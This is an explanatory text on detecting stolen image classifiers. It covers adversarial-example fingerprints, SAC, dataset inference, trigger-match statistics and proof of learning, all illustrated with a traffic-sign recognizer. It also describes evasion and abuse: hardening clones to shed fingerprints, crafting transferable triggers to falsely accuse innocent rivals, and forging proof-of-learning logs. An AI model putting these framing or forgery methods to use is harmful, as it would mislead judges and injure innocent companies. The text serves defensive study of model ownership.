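loss = max(0, Z_stop − Z_target + k) + max(0, highest score of any other class − Z_stop)

Suppose k is 2 and the original model gives the photograph a score of 9 for "stop", 1 for "no entry" (the target) and at most 5 for any other sign. The loss is 10 + 0 = 10. After IPGuard adjusts the photograph, the scores might be 4 for "stop", 6 for "no entry" and at most 3 for the rest. The loss is now zero, so IPGuard makes no more changes. The original model now labels the photograph "no entry", but only by a small margin over "stop".

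The number k sets that margin. Slight changes to a stolen model can change the label if k is too small, while independent models may also output "no entry" if k is too large.

The provider sends 100 such pictures to the suspect model and calculates the matching rate, the share of pictures that both it and the original label the same way. Making the pictures took 38 seconds for a CIFAR-10 classifier and about two hours for an ImageNet one.

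Cao and colleagues tested 15 copies of their CIFAR-10 classifier that they had modified by fine-tuning (training the stolen weights further), retraining or pruning. The matching rates were 71% to 100%. For 80 independent models, the rates were at most 9%, even though 50 of them had the same design and public training data as the original.

All the modified copies started with the original's weights. Cao and colleagues didn't test clones made by extraction, which IPGuard turned out to detect poorly. In a CIFAR-10 test reported in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019), clones gave the expected label for 17.6% of the pictures and independent models for 16.3%.

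The reason is probably the same as for ordinary trigger sets, since the attacker's street photographs reveal little about the region between a stop sign and the sign it resembles least.

### Altered pictures that fool only clones

Lukas and colleagues include extraction in the design of the fingerprint. The provider first trains 18 clones of its own on the original's answers and 18 independent models on the true labels. It then looks for conferrable examples, which are adversarial examples that make the original and its clones give the same wrong label but don't have this effect on independent models. The score for a picture is:

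conferrability = (share of clones that give the label) × (1 − share of independent models that give it)

If 17 of the 18 clones classify an altered stop sign as "yield" and 2 of the 18 independent models do too, the score is 17/18 × 16/18 = 0.84. Lukas and colleagues keep only pictures that score at least 0.95. With 18 models of each kind, a picture reaches that score only if every clone gives the label and no independent model does.

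The separation is much weaker on models that the provider didn't train. With the smallest alterations tested, new CIFAR-10 clones gave the expected label for 85% of the pictures, and new independent models did for 42%. With the largest alterations, the rates were 98% and 75%. Random guessing would give 10%. Lukas and colleagues explain that many of the pictures lie between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, which independent models also confuse. They also found that models trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses.

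A provider can still set a threshold between the two groups. Researchers often measure how well a fingerprint separates them with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen clone looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen independent model. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In a test on ten retrained clones and independent models, Lukas and colleagues reported an AUC of 1.0 for conferrable examples and 0.63 for IPGuard.

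A repeat of the experiment used small ImageNet pictures in 100 classes. Clones trained on the original's answers matched the original on 76% to 99% of the pictures, while independent models matched it on 34% to 61%. The clone made with Knockoff Nets matched it on 98%.

### Correlations among a model's answers

In SAC ("sample correlation"), Guan and colleagues compare each model's answers with one another instead of checking them one by one. They assume that if the original gives similar answers to two pictures, a clone probably will too.

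Suppose the provider sends three confusing photographs to its original model, a clone and an independent model. Each answer below gives the probabilities for "stop", "yield" and "no entry". The figures are invented.

| Photograph | Original | Clone | Independent model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
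| 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 |

For every pair of photographs, SAC calculates the cosine similarity of the two answers. It multiplies the matching probabilities, adds up the results, and divides by the lengths of the two lists (the length is the square root of the sum of squares). For the original's answers to photographs 1 and 2:

(0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (√0.66 × √0.54) = 0.59 / 0.597 = 0.988

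Doing this for all pairs gives a matrix for each model:

| Row of the matrix | Original | Clone | Independent model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph 1 | 1, 0.988, 0.258 | 1, 0.983, 0.333 | 1, 0.258, 0.285 |
| Photograph 2 | 0.988, 1, 0.285 | 0.983, 1, 0.381 | 0.258, 1, 0.988 |
| Photograph 3 | 0.258, 0.285, 1 | 0.333, 0.381, 1 | 0.285, 0.988, 1 |

The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their matrices, divided by the number of entries. Each pair of photographs appears twice, so the results are:

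- original to clone: 2 × (0.005 + 0.076 + 0.096) / 9 = 0.039
- original to independent model: 2 × (0.731 + 0.027 + 0.704) / 9 = 0.325

With a threshold of 0.1, for example, SAC would flag the clone but not the independent model. The independent model gave exactly the same answer as the original to photograph 1, but it didn't look like a copy because it grouped the photographs differently.

A rival can't defeat SAC just by renaming or reordering the classes, because SAC doesn't compare the two models' class lists. SAC also makes it easier to detect an attacker who steals the weights and adapts them to new classes. IPGuard and conferrable examples need the original model's classes, so Guan and colleagues couldn't use them on such copies.

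The choice of images matters because accurate models all classify easy ones similarly. One version of SAC uses images that both the original and a few clones trained by the provider misclassify. Another pastes parts of different images together, which makes them hard to classify, and the provider doesn't have to train any clones. For CIFAR-10, preparing the pasted images took 4.5 seconds, compared with about seven hours for conferrable examples.

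Guan and colleagues tested all these fingerprints on clones of several designs. The table gives the AUC. In the rows marked "hardened", the attacker also trained the clone to resist adversarial examples.

| Original | Clone trained on | IPGuard | Conferrable examples | SAC, misread pictures | SAC, pasted pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Soft labels | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
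| CIFAR-10 | Hard labels | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hard labels, hardened | 0.54 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Soft labels | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Hard labels | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Hard labels, hardened | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Conferrable examples did worse on CIFAR-10 than in Lukas and colleagues' test, perhaps because the clones covered more designs. Both fingerprints based on adversarial examples did little better than chance against hardened clones on CIFAR-10. These clones were still 77% to 84% accurate, about three percentage points less than clones trained on hard labels alone.

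*Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024) applies the same calculation to face recognizers. The method suits face services that return only similarity scores, because the score for two photographs could be used directly as an entry in the matrix. A provider could submit all 4,950 pairs of 100 photographs to its own service and the rival's, then compare the scores. It would first have to adjust for different scales, since a score of 80 may not mean the same thing in both services.

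### Dataset inference

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) bases its test for cloning on the provider's training data. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training pictures. A clone learns from the original's outputs, so its boundary may also be unusually far from those pictures, even if the attacker never had them.

The provider can estimate these distances with hard labels alone, using a procedure called Blind Walk:

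1. It sends the suspect a training picture, such as a stop sign.
2. It chooses a random pattern of noise and adds a little more of it at each step until the label changes. If each step has length 0.1 and the label changes at the seventh, the distance is 0.7.
3. It repeats this with other random patterns, 30 in all, to get 30 distances for the picture.
4. It does the same for other training pictures and for an equal number of pictures that the original never trained on.
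5. A small network turns each picture's 30 distances into one score. The provider has already trained this network on the original, where it knows which pictures were in the training set. Training pictures should get lower scores.
6. A t-test checks whether the average score of the training pictures is lower than that of the other pictures by more than chance would explain.

For m pictures of each kind, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the test uses:

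t = (average for other pictures − average for training pictures) / √(s₁²/m + s₂²/m)

Suppose the averages differ by 0.3 and both standard deviations are 0.8. With ten pictures of each kind, t is 0.84 and the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a t at least that high, is about 21%. With 100 pictures of each kind, t is 2.65 and the p-value falls to about 0.4%. Even a slight difference can therefore become strong evidence if the provider tests enough pictures.

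Maini and colleagues report these p-values for Blind Walk with ten training pictures:

| Suspect | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original itself | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Fine-tuned copy | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| New model trained on the provider's data | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Clone, soft labels | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Clone, hard labels | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Independent model, different data | 0.675 | 1 |

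Ten pictures give only weak evidence against the CIFAR-100 clones. Maini and colleagues say that fewer than 50 are enough to reach a p-value of 1% under most attacks. Full access to the suspect model's weights helped in some cases. For the soft-label CIFAR-100 clone, it cut the number of pictures needed from 40 to 20.

The p-values may be lower than a provider would typically get from a single test. Maini and colleagues ran each test 100 times with different pictures and combined the results with the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest values. The harmonic mean of 0.5 and 0.001, for example, is 0.002. The table also has only one independent model per collection, so it doesn't show how often the test would flag independent models.

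### A simple baseline does nearly as well

Godinot and colleagues re-implemented four published fingerprints, including IPGuard and SAC, and compared them with their own method, which sends only pictures that the original model misreads. They tested on photographs of dogs and flowers and on CIFAR-10. The next table gives the share of stolen models detected with 100 queries at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

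ModelDiff compares how much a model's answer changes between a picture and an adversarial version of it. ZestOfLIME compares answers to many variations of the same pictures.

| Fingerprint | Fine-tuned copy | Pruned copy | Clone, soft labels | Clone, hard labels | Clone, hard labels, hardened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random ordinary pictures | 100% | 71% | 46% | 7% | 6% |
| IPGuard | 100% | 94% | 64% | 12% | 2% |
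| ModelDiff | 100% | 94% | 59% | 14% | 16% |
| ZestOfLIME | 100% | 86% | 74% | 38% | 29% |
| SAC | 100% | 92% | 81% | 59% | 100% |
| Misread pictures only | 100% | 91% | 78% | 46% | 92% |

Every fingerprint caught the fine-tuned copies, and so did random pictures. Catching such copies is therefore no evidence that a fingerprint can detect extraction. At a 5% false-alarm rate, flagging suspects at random would catch 5% of clones, and by that standard IPGuard was of little use against clones trained on hard labels. SAC was the best method overall but missed 41% of those clones.

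The simple baseline nearly matched SAC and beat the methods based on adversarial examples on all three kinds of clone. It needs only a list of the original model's mistakes, without simulated clones or altered pictures. A provider should therefore try it before trying anything more complicated, and be sceptical of a new fingerprint that hasn't been compared with it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ZestOfLIME, which normally uses 1,000 to 128,000 queries. The last column also needs caution, because the hardened clones came only from SACBench, the CIFAR-10 benchmark that Guan and colleagues created for SAC. Godinot and colleagues found that SACBench's stolen and independent models were unusually easy to tell apart, which may be why SAC and the baseline caught more hardened clones than ordinary ones.

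Most methods stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries, and SAC and ModelDiff did worse with 400 than with 100. Godinot and colleagues also combined parts of the four methods into about 100 new ones. Starting from pictures that the original model had misclassified raised IPGuard's detection rate on the dog and flower benchmark by ten percentage points.

*FBI* (2022) also supports using ordinary pictures as queries. With 100 queries and a false-alarm rate of 5%, its method detected 95.2% of the altered models tested, compared with 66.9% for IPGuard. The hardest alteration to detect was randomized smoothing, in which a model averages its answers over several noisy versions of each picture.

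### Rivals that return less or refuse to answer

If a rival's service returns only hard labels, the provider can use IPGuard, conferrable examples, misread pictures and Blind Walk unchanged. For SAC, Guan and colleagues replace each label with artificial probabilities, such as 0.8 for the chosen class and 0.1 for each of the other two. In the three-photograph example, the distance from the original would then be 0 for the clone and 0.33 for the independent model.

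With this change, SAC still had an AUC of 1.0 for all three kinds of CIFAR-10 clone. It failed when the attacker had retrained all the stolen weights for a new set of classes. The AUC there was 0, so every stolen model looked less suspicious than every independent one.

The kind of labels the provider itself returned to the attacker seems to matter more. In Godinot and colleagues' test, SAC detected 81% of clones trained on soft labels but 59% of those trained on hard labels, and IPGuard's detection rate fell from 64% to 12%. Returning only hard labels therefore weakens these fingerprints, as it does most watermarks.

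A rival may try to recognize the test queries and refuse to answer them or return random labels. Lukas and colleagues trained a detector on adversarial examples and used it to look for their fingerprint pictures. For fingerprints with small alterations, its AUC was only 0.67. Test queries are so rare that a rival using such a detector could spoil many ordinary answers for each test query it blocks. If the detector wrongly rejected 5% of ordinary pictures, a rival that receives a million queries would spoil about 50,000 answers to block some of the provider's 100 test queries.

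Misread photographs should be even harder to recognize, since they are ordinary pictures. Blind Walk is much easier to notice because it sends about 300 versions of each picture, adding increasing noise in fixed directions, which is the sort of traffic that a monitor like SEAT is designed to detect. It also requires the provider to show the rival some of its private training pictures, which could be a serious privacy problem for a face or voice service.

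The rival can also remove a fingerprint during training. When Lukas and colleagues trained clones from the start to resist adversarial examples, the matching rate for conferrable examples fell to 15%. These clones were 89.8% accurate, slightly better than the original. Starting with a pre-trained network also removed the fingerprint if the attacker had the original's training pictures, but not if the attacker used a related collection. The camera maker might therefore escape this test unintentionally if it adapts a pre-trained network and its street footage is similar enough to the provider's data.

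### Models trained on the same public data

Many traffic-sign recognizers may have been trained on GTSRB, the public dataset used in the running example. Shared training data can make independent models match a fingerprint more often, but the effect depends on the method. IPGuard's matching rates stayed below 10% for independent models trained on the same data as the original. With conferrable examples, independent models matched considerably more often if they were trained on CIFAR-10, as the original was, than if they were trained on a different dataset. A threshold based on models trained on different data would therefore be too low.

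Dataset inference has the most serious problem, because it tests whether a model learned from certain pictures, directly or through another model's answers. The new model in Maini and colleagues' table was trained on the same data as the original without using its answers, yet the evidence against it was far stronger than against any clone. They counted this as theft because the data was supposed to be private. If both companies had trained on the public GTSRB dataset, the same result would lead to a false accusation. A provider should therefore use dataset inference only with pictures that it collected itself and never published, and check that the rival couldn't have obtained them legitimately.

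## Testing a suspect model and avoiding false accusations

Suppose a rival's traffic-sign service gives the provider's secret label for 40 of 100 triggers. This could be overwhelming evidence of cloning or hardly any, depending on how often models that weren't cloned give the same labels and whether the provider chose its triggers and threshold before it saw the rival's answers.

### The test, step by step

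The steps are the same for watermark triggers and for fingerprint pictures.

1. Before releasing the recognizer, the provider calculates a hash of the model file, the triggers, their labels and a random string, and has an outside service record the hash and the date. This is a commitment. It doesn't reveal the triggers, but changing any of them later would produce a different hash.
2. Before querying the suspect, the provider writes down how many triggers it will send, what counts as a match, how it will treat refused queries, and what threshold it will use.
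3. It trains or obtains independent models for the same task to serve as controls.
4. It runs the triggers on the original and the controls. The original should give nearly all the secret labels. (With DAWN, the original answers correctly, so the provider needs its record of the false answers instead.)
5. It sends the triggers to the suspect from an ordinary account, mixed with street photographs, and saves every answer. A lawyer should check the rival's terms of service first.
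6. It compares the suspect's matches with those of the controls.
7. An outside expert checks the commitment, trains new controls and repeats the test. The provider should save some triggers for this, because the rival may block any that it has already noticed.

### Forty matches out of a hundred

Suppose an innocent model gives the secret label with probability p for each trigger, independently of the others. The chance of at least x matches among n triggers is:

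sum over i from x to n of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i triggers out of n. For 40 or more matches out of 100, the results are:

| Rate in innocent models (p) | Chance of 40 or more matches | Accused out of 1,000 innocent models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 43 | 2 in 10³⁸ | Practically none |
| 10% | 3 in 10¹⁵ | Practically none |
| 20% | 4 in a million | Practically none |
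| 30% | 2% | About 20 |
| 40% | 54% | About 540 |

At a rate of 30%, a provider that screens 1,000 innocent models would accuse about 20 of them. To keep the chance of any false accusation below 1%, the provider would have to require 51 matches instead of 40.

As with a query monitor's alarms, the probability that an accused model is innocent depends on how rare clones are, so the 2% is not that probability either.

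### Why the control rate has to be measured

In practice, an innocent model doesn't pick one of the 43 signs at random, although the first row of the table assumes it does. If a trigger is a painting with a large red circle and its secret label is "no entry", many independent models might choose that label.

In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured how often independent models matched honestly made triggers. (This is not the group that tested the MMD monitor.) The table gives the highest rate they found for each method. The second collection contains ten ImageNet classes, and the face classifier has only two possible answers.

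| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ten classes | Faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Unrelated images with random labels | 10% | 15% | 26% |
| Entangled watermark | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| DAWN | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| Conferrable examples | 28% | 14% | 21% |
| Watermark hidden by an encoder | 23% | 30% | 55% |

One over the number of classes can therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the rate of coincidental matches. For conferrable examples on CIFAR-10, it would put the probability of 40 matches arising by coincidence at 3 in 10¹⁵, while the measured rate puts it at around 1%.

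Models are more likely to match if they share training data or design. Those trained on the same photographs can learn the same labelling errors, and those that start from the same public pre-trained network begin with the same features, so they may confuse the same signs. Liu and colleagues also tested pictures altered to mislead models in general. On CIFAR-10, the suspect matched 69% of these when it shared neither design nor training data with the accuser's model, 78% when it shared the data, and 100% when it shared the design. The effects may be smaller for ordinary triggers, but some controls should still resemble the suspect as closely as possible. If the rival probably used GTSRB and a popular pre-trained network, the provider should train those controls the same way.

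An average over the controls can be misleading too. Suppose nine out of ten innocent models match 5% of the triggers and the tenth matches 55%, perhaps because it shares a pre-trained network with the original. The average is 10%, and for that rate the table puts the chance of an innocent model reaching 40 matches at 3 in 10¹⁵, when in fact one in ten would reach it. The formula also exaggerates the evidence if the triggers are alike, for instance because they all carry the same white square, since a model that matches one will probably match most of the others.

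Ranking the suspect against the controls avoids both problems. If an innocent suspect is like a random draw from the same population as the k controls, the chance that it scores higher than all of them is at most 1/(k + 1). That limit is 9% with ten controls and 1% with 99. Training 99 controls is practical for small models. At the training times Liu and colleagues report, it would take about 30 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10 and between four and five days for the face classifier. A provider with only a few controls shouldn't quote a probability like 3 in 10¹⁵, because that figure assumes that all innocent models behave alike.

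### Where to set the threshold

Liu and colleagues describe three possible thresholds: the highest match rate among independent models, the lowest among known copies, or an average of rates for both groups. For random labels on CIFAR-10, these thresholds were 10%, 48% and 29%, respectively. A suspect with a 40% match rate would be classed as a copy under the first and third rules but not the second, so a provider could get the verdict it wanted by choosing the rule after the test.

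The 48% is probably too high for a real clone. Liu and colleagues made their known copies by further training the original's weights on its answers, so the copies resembled the original more than a clone with its own weights would. A threshold based on these copies protects innocent rivals but may miss many clones.

Sometimes no threshold separates copies from independent models. With the entangled watermark on the face classifier, the highest rate among independent models was 3.7%, while the lowest among copies was 2.0%. A provider can discover such an overlap by testing its own models before it accuses anyone. *DeepTracer* (2025), which presents another watermark for image classifiers, sets a threshold of 20% after testing many marked and unmarked models. That figure applies to its own triggers, so a provider shouldn't reuse it for a different recognizer.

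### How an accuser can incriminate an innocent rival

So far the provider has been honest. Liu and colleagues asked what a dishonest one could do, even if it has to commit to its triggers before the rival's model exists. Their attack uses the fact that adversarial examples made for one model often fool others too:

1. The accuser trains a model on data similar to what future competitors will use, and a few more independent models for the same task.
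2. It alters ordinary photographs slightly until all these models give the same wrong label. For example, they might all read an altered stop sign as "yield".
3. It registers the altered photographs as its triggers, with a date.
4. When a competitor appears, the accuser asks for the test. The competitor's model makes many of the same mistakes, and the commitment is older than the model, so the claim passes every check.

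The accuser doesn't need to query the competitor's model in advance. Making 100 such triggers took 9 to 19 minutes, not counting the time to train the models.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 watermarks and fingerprints and tested the false-claim attack on six: random labels, entangled watermarks, the encoder-based watermark, DAWN, conferrable examples and dataset inference. With the averaged threshold, the attack succeeded against all six on all three collections. With the strictest threshold, they report that it failed only against the encoder-based watermark, but their figures show that it also failed against DAWN when the two CIFAR-10 models had different designs and training data. In that case, the suspect matched 69.3% of the false triggers, below the threshold of 76%.

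Liu and colleagues targeted Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that recognises features of faces, without knowing its design or training data. They prepared triggers with their own face classifier and two more models, and Rekognition gave the chosen wrong answer for about 68% of them. This exceeded the thresholds of all five methods that count matches, the highest of which was 59%. An accuser can also frame a model that is more accurate than their own. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose model was 75.0% accurate could frame one that was 86.3% accurate.

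Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, found a different weakness in fingerprints that measure how similar two models' answers are. An accuser can make the pictures so easy that every competent model gives the right answer with high confidence, and the models all look alike. The table shows distances from the original, and a smaller distance looks more suspicious. ModelDiff, ZestOfLIME and SAC are three of the fingerprints that Godinot and colleagues compared.

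| Fingerprint and photographs | Independent models, honest test | Independent models, easy pictures | Actual copies, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelDiff, dogs | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| ModelDiff, flowers | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.092 |
| ZestOfLIME, dogs | 0.177 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
| ZestOfLIME, flowers | 0.161 | 0.098 | 0.072 |
| SAC, dogs | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| SAC, flowers | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.081 |

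Under ModelDiff, the attack made independent models look closer than the average copy. Under ZestOfLIME they still looked somewhat farther away than the average copy, so whether the claim succeeds depends on the threshold. SAC barely separated copies from independent models among the dog classifiers, even without the attack. Godinot and colleagues got much better results with SAC on dogs and flowers, so its reliability seems to depend on which copies and independent models the tester chooses.

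### Remedies for false claims

Control models are a good defence against false accusations if someone other than the accuser supplies them. Liu and colleagues' hostile triggers that work on the suspect should also work on the judge's own independent models. If those models match 70% of the triggers, a suspect that matches 68% is unremarkable. Liu and colleagues suggest that a judge reject any claim whose triggers would identify all of the judge's independent models as copies. The judge has to limit how often an accuser can bring claims. Otherwise, the accuser could use repeated disputes to learn about the independent models and find triggers that don't work on them.

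This defence needs the dated commitment, because an accuser who can query the suspect before choosing the triggers can select ones that fool the suspect but not the controls. This seems to be a problem for fingerprints, whose great advantage is that the provider can make them after a rival appears. Liu and colleagues solve it by having the provider commit only to the model file in advance and letting the judge generate or check the fingerprint when a dispute arises.

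A judge can also generate watermark triggers, but then every provider has to involve the judge before releasing a model, even though most models never cause a dispute. The approach doesn't work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries, or for dataset inference, because the accuser can manipulate the training data beforehand. For DAWN, customers could sign their queries so the provider can't alter them later, though a provider could still get a friendly customer to send hostile pictures.

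The accuser could also provide a cryptographic proof that they followed the prescribed method. For a watermark, such a proof can't show that the accuser picked the triggers honestly. For a fingerprint, it would have to cover the training of the whole model, which Liu and colleagues think would take an overwhelming amount of computation.

The accused company can also protect itself by training its model to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the match rate for hostile triggers from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points and made training take 3 to 30 times as long. The reduced match rate is still above the averaged threshold of 29% for random labels.

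Shao and colleagues change the fingerprint instead. The owner first registers a target list of values, each 1 or −1, and then alters the test pictures until measurements of the original model's answers reproduce the list. A suspect model must reproduce the list too, so matching the original's answers on easy pictures is no longer enough. Shao and colleagues report that in their own tests, the method stopped all false claims, caused no false alarms on independent models and still identified every copy. Its main version needs raw class scores, which many services don't return.

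Asokan, in *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, concludes that protection against false accusations still needs improvement. He worked on the false-claims study himself.

### Innocent models that dataset inference accuses

Dataset inference can accuse an innocent rival even if everyone is honest. The test, by Maini and colleagues, checks whether a suspect model treats the provider's training pictures differently from other pictures. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) randomly split the CIFAR-10 training pictures into two halves of 25,000. They trained the original model on one half and an independent model on the other, then ran the test with ten of the original model's training pictures.

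| Model | p-value, CIFAR-10 | p-value, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Independent, trained on the other half | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 |
| Independent, trained on the comparison pictures | 0.46 | 0.67 |

The test would wrongly identify the independent model in the second row as a copy. Maini and colleagues missed this problem because their only independent model, like the one in the last row, was trained on the same pictures that the test uses for comparison, which made it an unusually favourable control.

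Using more pictures lowered the p-value further, which made the false accusation stronger. Szyller and colleagues also tried giving the scoring network more data and more layers, but the p-values for the independent CIFAR-10 model were still about 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁷. The test can also miss theft. A model trained on the provider's stolen pictures, but hardened against adversarial examples, got p-values of 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100. Hardening lowered its accuracy by 6 and 13 percentage points, respectively.

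Two companies that photograph German road signs could easily be in the same position as the two halves of CIFAR-10. A tiny p-value would then mean only that the pictures differ in some way that the suspect responds to. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found the same weakness in tests of language models, where even slight differences between the suspect texts and the comparison texts caused many false positives. A provider whose training photographs show signs in sunshine could deliberately exploit this by choosing comparison photographs taken in fog, since nearly any competent model will treat the two groups differently. Running the same test on several controls would reveal the problem.

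### Two companies that claim the same model

The accused camera maker might claim that the provider copied its model. It could even produce its own triggers that work on the provider's recognizer, since anyone with access to a finished model can search for inputs that give the result they want.

*MeMark* (2026), which describes a watermark for spiking neural networks, tests such a search. The dishonest claimant had access to the model's internals but didn't change its weights. At first, the model's responses matched 16 of the 32 bits in the claimant's secret key, no better than guessing. After the claimant chose outputs that fit the model's existing biases, the responses matched all 32.

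A dated commitment defeats this trick if the real owner registered first. Under the rule that Shao and colleagues describe, the later of two conflicting registrations is invalid. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), on fingerprints for language models, points out that a commitment also prevents an honest owner from searching afterwards for a key that happens to fit somebody else's model.

But claimants can register many keys in advance, and *MeMark* warns that this raises the chance of a match. If each of 1,000 registered trigger sets has a 0.1% chance of matching an innocent model, the chance that at least one matches is 63%. The register should therefore record how many sets each company has entered, and a claimant should have to disclose them all.

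The date shows only who registered first. If the provider never registered its recognizer and the camera maker registers the clone, the rule favours the camera maker. The provider would then need other dated evidence, such as backups, invoices for labelling or query logs. According to Liu and colleagues, hardly anyone registers their models, and they knew of no existing model with a timestamp.

### Proof of learning

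A company can also try to prove that it trained its model itself. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes keeping a training log that contains the model's weights at regular intervals, the training settings, and which pictures the model learned from at each step, with hashes of those pictures. The owner encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date.

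The verifier picks a stretch of the training, loads the weights logged at the start of it, and trains for k steps on the logged pictures. The result should be close to the next set of logged weights, but graphics cards introduce small random differences, so the verifier allows a distance of up to δ. To save time, it checks only the Q largest weight changes in each epoch (one pass through the training data).

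If the model trained for E epochs with S steps in each, the expected share of the training pictures that the verifier needs is:

1 − (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ

If training runs for 50 epochs of 400 steps and the verifier checks two 10-step intervals per epoch, it repeats only 5% of the training but needs about 92% of the pictures. For a face recognizer, that means handing over nearly all the faces. Verification takes relatively little computing. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), a later variant, it took 6.1% of the training time.

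If the model started from a pre-trained network, the verifier needs a proof for that network as well. Otherwise, a thief could take a stolen model, train it for a few more steps and log only those steps.

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) show how to forge logs that pass verification, using a fraction of the computation that earlier forgeries needed. The forgeries exploit the tolerance δ and the fact that the verifier checks only the largest changes, which lets the forger influence which steps the verifier repeats. Fang's co-authors include all seven people who proposed the method. The team concludes that nobody can prove such a check secure without a better theory of how deep networks learn.

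Even a perfect training log would not settle a dispute about a clone. The camera maker did train its own network, so it could produce an honest proof of learning. The log would show which labels the company used but not whether they came from human annotators or from the provider's service. An innocent rival could defend itself with such a log and its annotators' records.

| Evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
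| --- | --- | --- |
| Dated commitment | The model and triggers existed by that date and haven't changed | Who built the model, and whether the triggers would incriminate any model |
| Trusted judge | The test followed the rules and used fair controls | How the suspect's owner obtained its training labels |
| Proof of learning | Someone carried out the logged training, unless the log is a forgery | Where the labels came from |

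### From matching answers to a legal claim

If the rival's service matches far more triggers than any control, its model and the provider's behave alike in a way that independent models rarely do. This doesn't show that the rival trained on the provider's answers. The rival might have obtained the model file from a former employee, or both companies might have used the same pre-trained network or bought labels from the same supplier.

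The best evidence that a rival trained its model on the provider's answers is a mark that the provider put only in those answers. Suppose the rival's model repeats 40 of the wrong labels that DAWN gave to one account, and control models trained on correctly labelled versions of the same photographs repeat almost none. A leaked model file can't explain this result, because the file doesn't contain those errors. The provider can then use query logs to show that the account received the answers before the rival's model appeared. But the rival may have bought the labelled photographs from the account's owner without knowing where the labels came from.

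A trigger test cannot show whether anyone broke a contract or a law. For a contract claim, the provider would need to show that the customer accepted terms prohibiting the training of a competing model on the answers, and that this customer is the company behind the suspect model. A rival that bought the answers from somebody else may never have accepted the terms. Claims under copyright or trade-secret law depend on the country and on what the provider did to keep its model confidential.

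The procedures for testing ownership have a weak legal basis so far. The judge in Liu and colleagues' protocol is a technical role, and they discuss no court decisions. Shao and colleagues note that there are no mature legal provisions for the third-party verifier their method requires, and Zhao and colleagues say the legal implications of model extraction, especially for intellectual property, are underexplored. The technical papers don't establish whether any court has ruled on a cloned recognizer, so the provider's lawyers would have to look for decisions in the country where the provider plans to sue.
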